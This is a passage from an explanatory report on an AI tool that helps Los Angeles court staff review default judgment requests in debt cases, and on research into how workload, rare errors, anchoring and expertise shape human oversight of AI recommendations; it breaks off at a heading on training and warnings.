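The evidence is even thinner for the most serious defects, those that should stop a judgment altogether. Unaided students rejected the file in eight of 11 reviews, and aided students in nine of 11. When the company could fix the defects by amending its papers, unaided students rejected the file in 38 of 44 reviews, and aided students in 39 of 44.

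The pattern probably arose because students marked the proof as missing when they could not find it in a 55-page file, and the tool showed them where it was. A citation can lead a reviewer to evidence but cannot show that evidence is absent. The amount requested is the exception to the pattern, but it fits this explanation because the defect is a mismatch between two figures, and the tool can quote both. With so few defects, this explanation is only a plausible guess.

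The tool mostly prevented false rejections, which make a company with a sound claim file again and someone at the court read the file again. But the Los Angeles court rejects very few filings, so it can't be making many of these errors.

The students were far more willing to reject than the court is, which may have hidden some of the tool's value. Worledge and colleagues point out that unaided students already caught most defects, which left less room for improvement. Research attorneys who accept nearly everything have more to gain if they act on the tool's warnings. Whether they would depends on their habits and incentives, which the study can't show because its students received a gift card and had no backlog.

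### When the tool was wrong

The tool's accuracy figures imply that 106 of the 1,428 recommendations shown to aided students were wrong, including 27 on the last payment date and 23 on the debtor's address. The catch rate is the share of these errors that the students caught.

The team counted a case as over-reliance when the aided student accepted a wrong recommendation and the unaided student got the same requirement right in the same file. In a made-up example, the tool overlooks an expired deadline in 20 reviews. Unaided students spot the problem in 15 of them and aided students in 12. The gap of three suggests that the tool caused some students to miss the problem.

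Worledge and colleagues found similar gaps across the requirements, though each involved few cases. Students aided by the tool caught most of its mistakes. They also gained more from accepting correct recommendations than they lost from accepting wrong ones.

The method compares different people, so it cannot prove that the tool caused a particular miss. The aided student may have been less careful than the unaided one. Such differences should even out over many files, but the tool made only about a dozen mistakes on the charge-off balance and five on the sworn declaration.

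A less welcome result concerns what the reviewers added. The aided students made 91 errors, and the tool's recommendations alone contained 106. That difference of 15 was not statistically significant, and it conceals a good deal of movement in both directions. Suppose the students corrected 60 of the 106 wrong recommendations. That would leave 46 errors, so the other 45 must be cases in which the tool was right and the student's final answer was wrong. Whatever the true number of corrections was, the sum works the same way:

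correct recommendations wrongly overturned = wrong recommendations corrected − 15

Because the students corrected more than half of the wrong recommendations, they must have overturned at least 39 correct ones. A few of these may be requirements that the website filled in when time ran out. The rest are cases of under-reliance on the tool. On the amount requested, the tool alone made 14 errors and the aided students made 19, so the review added more errors than it removed.

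These totals mean that a court should not assume that human review will correct the tool's errors without adding new ones. They don't justify removing the reviewer, because they count every error equally. Spotting one lawsuit filed after the deadline helps a defendant more than several needless queries about an address harm the company.

Schwartz warns that a mistake built into a court-wide tool will recur far more consistently than one judge's mistake. Debt cases are especially exposed because a few companies file so many of them. Pew Charitable Trusts reported that one debt buyer, LVNV Funding, filed 23% of debt lawsuits in 2025 in the four states with data. If a tool misreads the standard form of a company that size, it may repeat the mistake in thousands of files, and reviewers who catch it half the time would still miss it in many of them.

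The team did test for one systematic fault by replacing the defendants' names in 155 files with names associated with different racial groups and genders, then running the tool on each version. Average accuracy differed by less than one percentage point between any two groups. The test did not include a reviewer, and it changed only names, although addresses and spending records can also reveal a person's background.

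### What the comparison leaves open

The aided students saw a recommendation, an explanation and cited quotations together, along with the original creditor and account number, which the tool had picked out of the file. The study supports the claim that this combination improves accuracy, but it cannot show how much of the gain came from the citations, because no group saw recommendations without them. Research from other settings, covered later, has tried to isolate the effect of citations.

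Both groups also worked through an explicit checklist, though the court's own procedure has no standard one. Worledge and colleagues acknowledge that the checklist may have made the unaided students more accurate. Research attorneys given both the tool and a checklist might therefore gain more than the students did. A printed checklist might also provide much of the benefit without AI, but the experiment had no group working in the court's usual way for comparison.

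Unfinished requirements counted as satisfied, so every defect a student did not reach became a miss. This probably affected unaided students more because they were slower, so some of the tool's advantage in catching defects may come from speed rather than better judgment. But it also kept slow students from wrongly rejecting valid items they did not reach. The average review took well under ten minutes, so students probably left few requirements unfinished, though a few files may have taken much longer.

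A tighter limit could change the results more. The team expects that unaided reviewers given only four minutes might miss more defects, which would make the tool look better on recall. But the measured time saving could shrink, because if both groups use the full four minutes, they take equally long.

The 89 defects and the 204 reviews in each group are not all independent observations. Some files went to more than one student in each group, so one faulty file can account for several of the defects. The reviews also came from a few dozen people, so one unusually careful or careless student could shift a result that depends on a handful of defects.

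The study's smaller results appear fragile when its two versions are compared. The later version has 12 fewer test files and 13 fewer reviews per group. The main findings barely changed, as the accuracy gain went from 4.9 to 5.3 points and the time saving stayed at 25.9%. But in the May version, Worledge and colleagues found that students using the tool caught 13 of 17 defects in the charge-off balance, compared with 14 for unaided students. In the later version, students using the tool caught 12 of 14, compared with 11. Because removing a dozen files can reverse differences this small, a court should not use them to choose which requirements to hand to the tool.

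Finally, the session lasted four hours. The students were using the tool for the first time and knew that researchers were watching. A research attorney who has used it for six months may have learned what mistakes it tends to make, or may have stopped opening the links.

### Whether the field study has begun

Worledge and colleagues planned a year-long study at the court to find out what happens under working conditions. According to the May version, the study would come before any permanent use of the tool.

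There is no public sign that the trial has started. In August 2026, the team was "piloting and evaluating" the tool with new funding, according to Stanford University's *AI tools aim to help tenants in eviction court* (2026). The only randomised trial the university described as under way tests redesigned notices for tenants facing eviction. The funder's project page, Stanford Impact Labs' *Fortifying Families through Digital Access to Justice*, also lists the tool as in pilot and says that it supports the court's staff attorneys but does not replace them. Neither these pages nor Stanford Law School's *Stanford Law's Rhode Center and Legal Design Lab Win Grant* gives a start date or any results for debt cases.

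The team can use a pilot to learn whether research attorneys find the tool usable. To learn whether the tool helps them catch more defects, the team also needs files reviewed without it for comparison, and reference answers for both sets. Producing reference answers for a sample of 1,000 files would take 700 hours, at three 14-minute readings per file.

The court's requirements may also change during the study. Worledge and colleagues report that the court is still refining its review criteria and that several judges are considering a stricter reading of the hearsay rules, which limit the use of second-hand statements as evidence. The team built the tool so that adding or removing a requirement doesn't mean rewriting the others. Each new requirement would still need its own test, since the results for the existing seven differ so much.

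## How does workload affect what reviewers catch?

Research attorneys in Los Angeles have about four minutes to check each default judgment request against more than a dozen requirements. That leaves about 20 seconds per requirement, or a little over four seconds for each page of an average 55-page file. The law students in the Los Angeles experiment worked more slowly, taking about 49 seconds per requirement without the tool and about 37 with it. At those speeds, twelve requirements would take almost ten minutes without the tool and more than seven with it.

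Research attorneys know these files better than the students did and are probably faster. But even working twice as fast as the aided students, they would need three minutes and 40 seconds to check twelve requirements. A reviewer with that workload has to choose what to check thoroughly.

### When a check is worth its cost

A simple model of that choice is that a reviewer under pressure opens a source only if:

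chance of an error × cost of missing it > cost of looking

Suppose a missed error takes five hours to fix, counting everyone's time. A check is then worthwhile if the error rate is higher than the time the check takes divided by five hours. The times below are invented.

| Check | Time | Worthwhile if the chance of an error is above |
|---|---|---|
| Open one highlighted line | 10 seconds | 0.06% (1 in 1,800) |
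| Search the rest of a 55-page file | 5 minutes | 1.7% (1 in 60) |
| Read a whole precedent | 20 minutes | 6.7% (1 in 15) |

The table assumes that a check always finds the error it is meant to find. If it finds only half of these errors, the error rate has to be twice as high to justify the check.

Reviewers under time pressure have more reason to skip a search, because each minute spent on one file delays the next. Suppose there is a 3% chance that the tool overlooked a page that changes the answer, and that missing this page would be as bad as losing 300 minutes of the reviewer's time under a normal workload. The expected loss is nine minutes, so a five-minute search is worthwhile. If a backlog makes her value each minute three times as highly, the search is equivalent to losing 15 minutes, so she skips it and opens only the highlighted line.

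Reviewers with heavy workloads therefore drop the slowest checks first. In a four-minute review, they have time to open a dozen highlighted lines, which takes two minutes, but not to search the whole file. In the imaginary debt case, a hurried reviewer could still notice that the cited entry is a late fee, but she would probably miss the returned payment on page 47, which the tool never cited.

Whether a check seems worthwhile also depends on whose harm the reviewer counts. A wrongful judgment harms a debtor who never appeared in court, but the debtor may never challenge it, so the error may cause the court almost no trouble. A reviewer who counts only the court's trouble may think hardly any check is worthwhile.

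### Finding an answer and checking it

A tool saves the most time when an answer is slow to find but quick to check. Worledge and colleagues found time savings of 30% to 34% on the four requirements where reviewers must search several pages for a fact, compared with 18% for the chain of title and 7% for the agreement to the debt. The last two figures were not statistically significant.

In an experiment by Nielsen and colleagues, 206 law students worked on legal complaints. AI highlighting cut the time they took by 30% with no measured loss of quality, while AI summaries alone improved neither speed nor quality. This is probably because highlights point readers to the original words, whereas checking a summary means reading the original anyway.

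Public defenders expect a similar pattern. Cheong, Liu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 17 American public defence professionals for *How Can AI Augment Access to Justice?*. The interviewees thought AI was most promising for searching large volumes of digital evidence. They saw a narrower role for it in legal research because they thought its results needed strict manual verification. A lawyer may still need 20 minutes to read a precedent that a tool found in seconds.

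The advantage disappears when the tool reports that evidence is missing, because the reviewer then has to search the file anyway.

### Why a better tool can mean less checking

Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, extends this reasoning to how long a reviewer should keep looking. The model assumes that the reviewer knows how often the tool is wrong, and that the chance of still not having found an error falls at a steady rate with time. In one example, an error takes five minutes to find on average, ten minutes to fix and 600 minutes to deal with if the reviewer misses it. Checking is then worthwhile only when the tool's error rate is above:

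average time to find an error ÷ (cost of missing it − cost of fixing it) = 5 ÷ 590 ≈ 0.85%

Above that rate, the best policy is to check until only 0.85% of all drafts go out with an error, however accurate the tool is. If the tool is wrong in 10% of drafts, this takes about 12 minutes per draft and the reviewer catches 92% of the errors. If it is wrong in 1%, the reviewer should spend only 50 seconds per draft and will catch 15%. The same number of errors gets through in both cases, so a low catch rate doesn't prove that a reviewer is careless.

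In this model, more accurate tools save time, but easier checking also reduces the number of errors that get through. If the average time to find an error falls from five minutes to two and a half, the share of drafts that go out with an error halves to 0.42%. With the tool that is wrong in 1% of drafts, the reviewer should also check for longer, about two minutes, because the reviewer now finds more errors per minute.

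Lijo tested part of this on an AI reviewer, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 5.5, which checked short financial briefs against company filings. The instructions stated the cost of each check and each missed error. In one test, 30% of the drafts contained an error, but Lijo told the reviewer the rate was 3%. The reviewer checked nothing in 29 of 40 reviews, and 22.5% of the briefs went out with a wrong figure. When given the true rate, it let no errors through. This is good evidence that an understated error rate can stop an AI reviewer from checking, but it doesn't show that people behave the same way.

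Engineers have long made a similar assumption about people. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* describes models in which operators look at information according to its expected value and the effort of getting it. In *Raising the Stakes* (2025), an experiment on decisions made with AI advice, people took longer when more was at stake, as these models would lead us to expect. But they also tended to accept more of the wrong advice, which does not fit the models. This second finding was a trend rather than a firm result, but if it is real, people did not spend all of the extra time checking effectively.

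### When errors are rare

A research attorney who spends four minutes on each file, with seven recommendations per file, reviews 15 files and 105 recommendations an hour. She would see about ten errors an hour if the tool were wrong 10% of the time, and about one if it were wrong 1% of the time. The Los Angeles tool was wrong on 7.4% of the recommendations shown to students. At that rate, she would see about eight errors an hour.

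People miss more targets when targets are rare, and the best field evidence comes from breast cancer screening. For *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (2013), Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe slipped 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without into the normal work of 14 hospital radiologists over nine months. Cancer remained rare, at about 1% of cases, and the radiologists missed 15 of the 50 added cancers (30%). Six of them later read all 100 cases in a laboratory session, where half the cases had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. All six found seven of the 15 cancers missed during normal work.

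The comparison is imperfect because the radiologists knew the second session was a study. Evans and colleagues argue that motivation should have been higher in the clinic, where the patients appeared to be real. A matched experiment would be impractical because radiologists would notice at once if half their patients had cancer.

Laboratory studies can change the frequency of targets while keeping the task the same. Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026), in *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications, including searches of medical images and simulated airport baggage. They separated two possible causes of a miss. Sensitivity is the ability to tell a target from everything else. The criterion is how much evidence a person needs before reporting a target:

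sensitivity = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

criterion = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The hit rate is the share of real targets that people report, and the false alarm rate is the share of harmless items they report. The function z converts each rate to a position on a bell curve.

When targets were rare, people were much more reluctant to report one, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets did not reliably change. Caruso and colleagues found signs that journals had favoured larger effects, so the true increase in reluctance may be smaller than the published average. They found no significant difference between professionals and novices.

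The mammography results fit this only in part. The published rates imply that the radiologists' criterion rose from about −0.3 in the laboratory to 0.2 in the clinic, so they needed more evidence before reporting cancer. Their sensitivity also fell, from about 1.8 to 1.4. This fall could be due to chance, because there were only 50 cancers, or working conditions in the clinic may have made cancers harder to spot.

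In a court, a reviewer with a higher criterion would notice something odd about a citation but let it pass because the last hundred were fine. Urging her to be more suspicious could reduce misses but lead her to override more correct recommendations. In *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025), participants given false feedback about missed cancers missed fewer cancers but raised more false alarms.

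### Do rare errors have the same effect in court?

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells* (2025), Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe asked medical experts and novices to identify abnormal blood cells without telling them how common such cells were. When participants learned after each answer whether it was correct, both groups became more reluctant to report abnormal cells as the cells became rarer. Without feedback, the effect was small or absent. Searching images differs from checking legal evidence, and court reviewers get much less feedback.

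Court reviewers seldom learn which errors they missed, so this result suggests that the effect could be weaker in court. But Lyu and colleagues cite experiments in which people who already knew that targets were rare missed more of them even without feedback. A court that tells its staff a tool is 99% accurate may likewise lead them to expect few errors.

Adding reviewers doesn't always reduce the number of errors missed. Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026), in *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, analysed an experiment in which students looked for cancerous blood cells and knew how common they were. When one cell in ten was cancerous, the students missed 51.1% of the cancerous cells. A majority vote among seven students missed even more, because it misses any cell that most of the voters miss.

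Letting any one reviewer stop a file would work better. Two reviewers who each miss 51% of errors would both miss only 26% if their misses were unrelated. But two colleagues with the same habits and backlog will often miss the same errors.

Adding known targets can help people find the real ones. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (2026), Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues had 102 students search screens of Ls for a T, which appeared on 10% of screens. Students found more of these Ts when the researchers mixed in 50 extra screens that contained a T and gave feedback on them. A later experiment used two kinds of target, and the benefit depended on how often the extra screens contained the matching kind. If the same holds in court, planting fake cases would mostly help reviewers spot other fake cases, and might do little to help them notice overlooked evidence.

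Research on automated systems is closer to the court's situation, because the rare targets are the machine's mistakes. *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential* describes a study in which people detected more failures when the system was less reliable, but even then fewer than people doing the task by hand.

A more accurate tool is still better. At 105 recommendations an hour, a tool that is wrong 1% of the time lets through about one error an hour even if nobody checks it. If the tool is wrong 10% of the time, reviewers have to catch 90% of its errors to do as well. As a tool improves, the court can rely less on reviewers to catch errors.

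### Experiments with time pressure

*Stuck on Suggestions* (Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues, 2026) tested whether time pressure makes experts follow wrong AI advice. Twenty-eight pathology experts estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images. They worked alone at first, then judged the same images two weeks later with an AI estimate in view. In both rounds, half the images came with a ten-second countdown.

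An estimate counted as correct if it fell on the right side of 25%, a threshold used in genetic testing. In 38 of the 560 aided judgments (about 7%), an expert who had been right alone gave a wrong answer after seeing a wrong AI estimate. Nineteen of these reversals happened with the countdown and 19 without it, so time pressure did not make them more common.

The countdown did make the experts rely more on the AI. On a scale from 0 (ignoring the AI estimate) to 1 (adopting it completely), Rosbach and colleagues found that average reliance rose from 0.48 to 0.54. In the 38 reversals, the average distance from the true percentage grew from about 19 points to 28, though the comparison is rough because there were so few cases.

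The AI still helped experts under time pressure. With the countdown, they were off by an average of 15.3 points working alone and 12.2 with the AI. Without the countdown, the averages were 13.6 and 11.7. A court could likewise get better results overall but worse ones when the tool is wrong.

Researchers disagree about how consistent the wider evidence on time pressure is. *Offloading Score* (2026), a study of how much programmers rely on AI, says there is robust evidence that time pressure increases reliance on tools. It cites seven papers, including earlier work by Rosbach and colleagues, who call the findings mixed. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (2025) cites a study in which people with more time were more likely to drop their first answer and accept the AI's. It also describes a study in which people under time pressure were faster, with similar accuracy, when they saw the AI's advice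 before forming their own view.

These results are compatible if time pressure makes people keep the answer they started with, since reconsidering it takes time. Under pressure, reviewers who decide before seeing the AI's recommendation may be less influenced by it, while those who start from the recommendation may be more likely to accept it. The second pattern is more likely with the Los Angeles tool because it shows its recommendation first.

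None of these experiments used judges, research attorneys or clerks. Rosbach and colleagues note that pressure at work usually comes from the number of cases waiting rather than a countdown. The Los Angeles experiment gave every student the same ten-minute limit, so it can't show how catch rates change as the time per file falls. A direct test would give court staff the same files with a limit of four, seven or ten minutes per file, both with and without the tool.

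### Where the saved time goes

If the Los Angeles court receives 30,000 requests a year and spends four minutes on each, the work takes 2,000 hours. A 25.9% saving, the figure from the student experiment, would free about 520 hours. Staff could use that time to search about 6,200 files, roughly one in five, for five minutes each, or to handle about 10,500 more requests at the new speed. Both figures assume that the percentage saving would hold at the court's much faster pace.

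The case for more checking is that the court currently lacks the time to do the job properly. Worledge and colleagues argue that a tool could give courts capacity to reconsider which rules they enforce and how strictly. Lijo's model also supports using some of the saved time for checking, because checks that once took too much effort become worthwhile when they take less.

Delay also harms people, which is the argument for taking on more cases. A company with a valid claim has to wait for its judgment, and attorneys busy with debt files can't do other work. The number of collection cases in Los Angeles has risen since 2022, and Worledge and colleagues warn that debt buyers may use AI to file even more. In Pakistan, a trial that gave working judges AI tools found higher case resolution (discussed in a later section).

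People may not spend the saved time on checking even when they are free to. On average, the aided students used less than half of their ten minutes per file, yet still missed some defects. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) reports a similar result for people checking the work of AI agents. A new display helped them find errors faster and made them more confident, but did not meaningfully improve their accuracy.

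A smaller caseload lets an attorney read more of each file, while an AI tool may save her time because she reads less. She may then know too little about the file to notice what the tool left out. *Predicting Return-to-Manual Performance in Lower- and Higher-Degree Automation* cites a meta-analysis in which more automation reduced workload and improved routine performance, but left people worse at taking over when the automation failed.

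Because filings are rising and reviewers tend to stop early, the time is more likely to go to extra cases than to more checking. To get more checking, the court would probably have to set aside hours for it in advance, for example by requiring a full search of every fifth file.

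## When do reviewers trust the tool too much or too little?

A research attorney with plenty of time can still accept a wrong finding because she saw the tool's answer before forming her own. She can also reject a correct finding because an earlier mistake by the tool made her distrust it. Her average trust in the tool matters less than whether her trust drops when the tool is wrong.

### Two reviewers with the same override rate

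Suppose two research attorneys, Ana and Ben, each review 200 recommendations. The tool is right in 180 cases and wrong in 20.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Recommendations accepted | 180 (90%) | 180 (90%) |
| Wrong recommendations rejected, out of 20 | 16 | 2 |
| Correct recommendations rejected, out of 180 | 4 | 18 |

They follow the tool equally often, but Ana catches 80% of its errors and Ben catches 10%. Ben also rejects 10% of the correct recommendations, so he would do just as well by picking 20 files at random. A simple score separates them:

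selectivity = catch rate − share of correct recommendations rejected

Ana's selectivity is about 78 points and Ben's is zero. If the court tells Ben to be twice as suspicious, he will reject 40 recommendations, catching two more errors but also rejecting 18 more correct recommendations. His selectivity will still be zero. To improve it, he needs some way to tell which recommendations are wrong.

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2022) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendations. When they overrode it, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, and most of them chose which recommendations to override no better than chance. The other 10% may have known something useful that the algorithm did not take into account.

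### How a recommendation changes a decision

The first answer a person sees tends to pull their own estimate towards it, an effect called anchoring. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi list several studies of anchoring in legal decisions made without AI. One of them, by Bushway, Owens and Piehl, examined cases where arithmetic mistakes in applying sentencing guidelines had made the recommended sentence too high or too low. Albright (2025) reports in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* that these mistakes changed the sentences judges gave. This is rare evidence of how real judges respond to wrong recommendations, though the judges may have assumed that the arithmetic was right.

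A ready answer can also stop reviewers from looking for other evidence. Kazim and Tomlinson (2023), in *Automation Bias and the Principles of Judicial Review*, distinguish commission errors, in which a reviewer follows wrong advice, from omission errors, in which a reviewer overlooks a problem that the system failed to flag. Missing the returned payment on page 47 of the imaginary debt file would be an omission error. Kazim and Tomlinson report that people under a heavy mental load may over-rely on a system even if they have little trust in it. A court that surveys its staff about trust could miss this over-reliance.

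Some people defer to a system because they believe it is more accurate than they are. Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026) tested for this in *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* by showing 1,339 Greek teachers a student's exercise with a suggested grade of 5 out of 10. A list marked each of the five answers as correct or incorrect, so teachers could work out the fair grade, which was 8 in one version and 2 in the other. Half the teachers read that a colleague had suggested the grade, and half that an AI had.

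When the suggested grade was too low, teachers' own grades were off by an average of 1.39 points if the suggestion was labeled as a colleague's and 1.59 if it was labeled as an AI's. Goulas and colleagues estimated the increase at 22% after adjusting for differences between the teachers. When the suggested grade was too high, the label made no significant difference. Deference may therefore depend on which way the tool errs, so a court should test wrong approvals and wrong rejections separately.

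Goulas and colleagues attribute much of the effect to teachers seeing the AI as competent. That explanation is hard to accept because they also report that teachers rated the AI as less able than a human colleague in both versions. Other evidence on deference is mixed too. In *Authority Bias in Human-AI Decision Making* (2026), AI appraisals consistently swayed 977 people screening research abstracts. But Kazim and Tomlinson describe three Dutch studies (2,854 participants in total) in which people were no more likely to follow a prediction from an algorithm than the same prediction from a human expert.

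Finally, a recommendation can let a judge share the blame for a bad decision. Albright studied bail decisions in Kentucky, where judges could already see whether an algorithm rated a defendant as low, moderate or high risk. In June 2011, the state also began recommending that judges not require money bail for low-risk and moderate-risk defendants. The risk calculation stayed the same, so better predictions could not explain any change in decisions.

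Decisions not to require money bail rose by about 50% for these defendants. The new policy also required judges to consider the risk ratings, so part of that increase may have come from judges who had previously ignored them. After allowing for this, Albright estimates that the recommendations alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases near the line between moderate and high risk. Lenient decisions rose by about 15 percentage points even for people facing minor charges with no risk factors, who were obviously low risk.

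Albright's explanation is that judges who follow a recommendation take less of the blame if the defendant then commits a crime. The data fit that explanation, but judges may also have read the recommendation as what the state wanted them to do. *Assessing the Risks of Risk Assessments* (2025) provides some support for the blame explanation. It reports, from interviews with judges in four large American criminal courts, that judges cited risk scores selectively to justify punitive pretrial decisions. A judge who uses a score to deflect blame may already doubt it, so telling that judge about its error rate would not help much.

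### Two experiments on seeing the AI's answer first

In *The impact of AI errors in a human-in-the-loop process*, Agudo, Liberal and colleagues (2024) tested whether people judge better if they commit to an answer before seeing the AI's. They modelled the task on RisCanvi, a system that rates the risk that prisoners in Catalonia will reoffend. Officials see the rating first and then confirm or change it. They reportedly disagree with it only 3.2% of the time, although about 18% of the prisoners it rates as high risk reoffend.

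In the first experiment, 150 Spanish adults recruited online each judged three criminal cases: a homicide, a threat and a trespass. For each case, they read seven witness statements that either all pointed towards guilt or all pointed towards innocence, though two were less clear than the rest. A fictitious AI rated the probability of guilt as high or low. Its rating matched the statements in the first two cases and contradicted them in the third.

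One group of 76 people saw the AI's rating, confirmed or changed it, and then gave their own judgment. The other 74 gave their own judgment first. Everyone could choose a high, medium or low probability of guilt. The results for the third case, where the AI was wrong, were:

| | AI's rating first | Own judgment first |
|---|---|---|
| Own judgment correct | 37% | 66% |
| Correct when confirming or changing the AI's rating | 34% | 43% |
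| Accepted the AI's wrong rating | 20% | 14% |

People who saw the wrong rating before judging the case were much less accurate than those who judged it first (34% against 66%). Once the second group saw the rating too, their accuracy fell to 43%, and the remaining difference between the groups could be due to chance.

Only 25 of the 150 participants accepted the wrong rating outright. Another 58 gave the correct answer, so the other 67 must have chosen "medium", which was also wrong. A court that counted overrides would count those 67 as having resisted the AI. Some of them would have been wrong without the AI's rating, because a third of the participants who judged first were wrong before they saw it.

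When the AI was right, reviewers did better if they saw its recommendation before judging the case themselves. Of those who saw it first, 63% judged both of the first two cases correctly, compared with 35% of those who judged first. If a tool is usually right, showing its recommendation first could therefore raise overall accuracy while lowering the share of the tool's errors that reviewers catch.

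The second experiment was larger and did not find that benefit. Agudo and colleagues recruited 260 Spanish speakers from several countries and gave each nine cases, three with a wrong AI rating. They removed the ambiguous witness statements and asked participants for their own estimate of the probability of guilt, from 0 (low) to 100 (high).

| Average judgment of guilt | AI's rating first (132 people) | Own judgment first (128 people) |
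|---|---|---|
| AI wrong, witnesses suggest innocence | 28.2 | 18.1 |
| AI wrong, witnesses suggest guilt | 70.8 | 79.8 |
| AI right, witnesses suggest innocence | 16.9 | 18.9 |
| AI right, witnesses suggest guilt | 81.3 | 77.8 |

A wrong rating moved judgments by nine or ten points, a medium-sized effect of about half a standard deviation. The differences in the last two rows were not statistically significant. The order again made little difference when people confirmed or changed the AI's ratings. In the AI-first group, 30% got all three wrongly rated cases right, compared with 31% in the judgment-first group.

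In both experiments, a wrong AI answer distorted the judgment that followed it, even in easy cases. Neither experiment showed that people make better final decisions when they judge a case before seeing the AI's answer. That question remains open, because Agudo and colleagues cite two earlier experiments, on pretrial risk and on choosing food, in which people who judged first made more accurate final decisions.

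The participants were laypeople, and only 12 of the 150 in the first experiment had worked or studied in the field of justice. The AI was wrong in a third of cases, cited no evidence and gave no reasons. The fall from 66% to 43% also compares two different tasks, giving a judgment and editing someone else's. No known replication has used judges or court staff. The Los Angeles experiment cannot show the effect of order, because all the aided students saw the tool's recommendation from the start.

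### When people reject correct advice

One visible mistake can make people distrust a tool that is usually right. Kazim and Tomlinson describe an experiment by Dzindolet and colleagues in which people trusted an automated aid at first, but came to distrust even reliable aids after seeing them make errors. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, but also led them to rely on it when they should not have.

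Bad publicity may have a similar effect. In the last of the three Dutch studies, civil servants were less likely to follow advice from an algorithm than from a human expert. The researchers linked this to a recent scandal in which the Dutch tax authority had used an algorithm that considered nationality when selecting benefit claimants to investigate.

People also reject advice that conflicts with what they already believe. In the second Dutch study, participants deciding which teachers' contracts to renew were more likely to follow a low score when the teacher had a Moroccan name. Kazim and Tomlinson cite a paper by Albright, which found that Kentucky judges were more likely to override a recommendation and impose harsher bail terms when the defendant was black. This was partly because judges in counties with more black residents followed the recommendations less often. If reviewers follow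 the tool only when they already agree with it, it cannot correct their mistakes.

Doctors may also benefit less from language models than they could. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 American physicians worked through written cases. The median score was 76% for those with access to a language model and 74% for those without it, which was not a significant difference. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without it. Some physicians may have rejected good answers, but others may never have seen one because they asked the model poor questions.

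Labeling a text as AI-written can by itself lower people's opinion of it. In *Algorithm Aversion Towards AI-Generated Multiple-Choice Questions*, students rated exam questions as less relevant and less well worded when the questions were labeled as written by ChatGPT, regardless of who actually wrote them. The difference was small, and ratings were high under both labels.

### Can human overseers stop a biased AI?

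The European Commission's Joint Research Centre ran a large experiment in which people followed bad advice and ignored good advice. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues describe it in *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*. The team first had 528 people in Italy and Germany add up numbers for five minutes and play a game in which they could repay a loan or keep the money. It then trained AI systems to predict who would do well. The "generic" version used gender and nationality and favoured men and Germans, while the "fair" version left both out.

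In the summer of 2023, 1,411 human resources and banking professionals from the same countries took part as employers or lenders. Each saw 12 pairs of applicants and chose one from each pair, earning more if the chosen applicant had performed well. About a third worked alone, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic AI. The team told those with an AI which version they had, and warned the generic group that relying on it might lead them to discriminate.

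The professionals followed the fair and generic versions of the AI equally often. Even when the AI strongly preferred one applicant, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, barely more than chance. This was still enough to change the overall outcome. Without AI, they favoured women over men. That preference disappeared with the fair AI and became a preference for men with the generic AI. The generic AI also led them to choose fewer Italians.

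Lenders and employers with the generic AI gained almost nothing from its useful information. The lenders earned an average of 109.8 points per loan, compared with 109.1 for lenders without AI. They would have earned 119.8 by following the AI every time. The employers chose applicants who had completed an average of 59.9 sums, while the applicants the AI recommended had completed 64.8.

In the data from Gaudeul and colleagues, professionals' stated preferences influenced their choices, but no more with AI than without it, so the AI neither corrected nor strengthened those preferences. This supports a narrower claim than the paper's conclusion that people overrode the fair AI to suit their own preferences.

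The longer report on the experiment, *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, 2025), adds that the professionals rated both versions as equally fair, although they had read which one could discriminate. How much they said they relied on the AI was also unrelated to how often they followed it. A court should therefore not use a staff survey to find out whether its reviewers rely on a tool too much.

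The task was artificial, and the professionals had little relevant expertise. Without AI, their choices earned no more than random ones would have. The researchers also did not test the AI on a separate set of applicants, so the benefit of following it may be overstated. The results are good evidence that a human decision-maker does not automatically remove a tool's bias, but weaker evidence about a research attorney who can look up the answer in a file.

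### Does expertise help?

The best evidence that expertise helps comes from radiology. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI. The first ten suggestions were correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct ratings when the AI was right | Correct ratings when the AI was wrong |
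|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

All three groups did about equally well with correct suggestions, so the most experienced radiologists were being more selective, not simply ignoring the AI. Wrong suggestions still misled them badly, though. The groups were small, and the suggestions did not come from a real product. In *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates*, the more senior radiology trainees were also much less susceptible to a language model's risk estimates, but only 20 trainees took part.

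Experience can also make people reject more advice, whether it is right or wrong. In the pathology experiment described earlier, Rosbach and colleagues found that more experienced experts relied less on the AI, and warn that such experts may also underuse accurate advice.

Other kinds of expertise do not seem to help, and may even hurt. Goulas and colleagues found that the AI label had the clearest effect on teachers with postgraduate degrees and those confident with technology, while years of teaching experience made no significant difference. The researchers advise caution about these comparisons because some of the groups' estimates overlap. The bail judges who overrode the algorithm so poorly were also experienced professionals.

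These results make sense if expertise helps mainly when the expert can see the right answer. A radiologist can recognise a tumour in an image, but a judge cannot tell by looking at a defendant whether that person will return to court. If this explanation is right, a research attorney's legal knowledge should help her notice that no sworn declaration covers a card statement, but help her much less in judging a risk score.

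### Training and warnings

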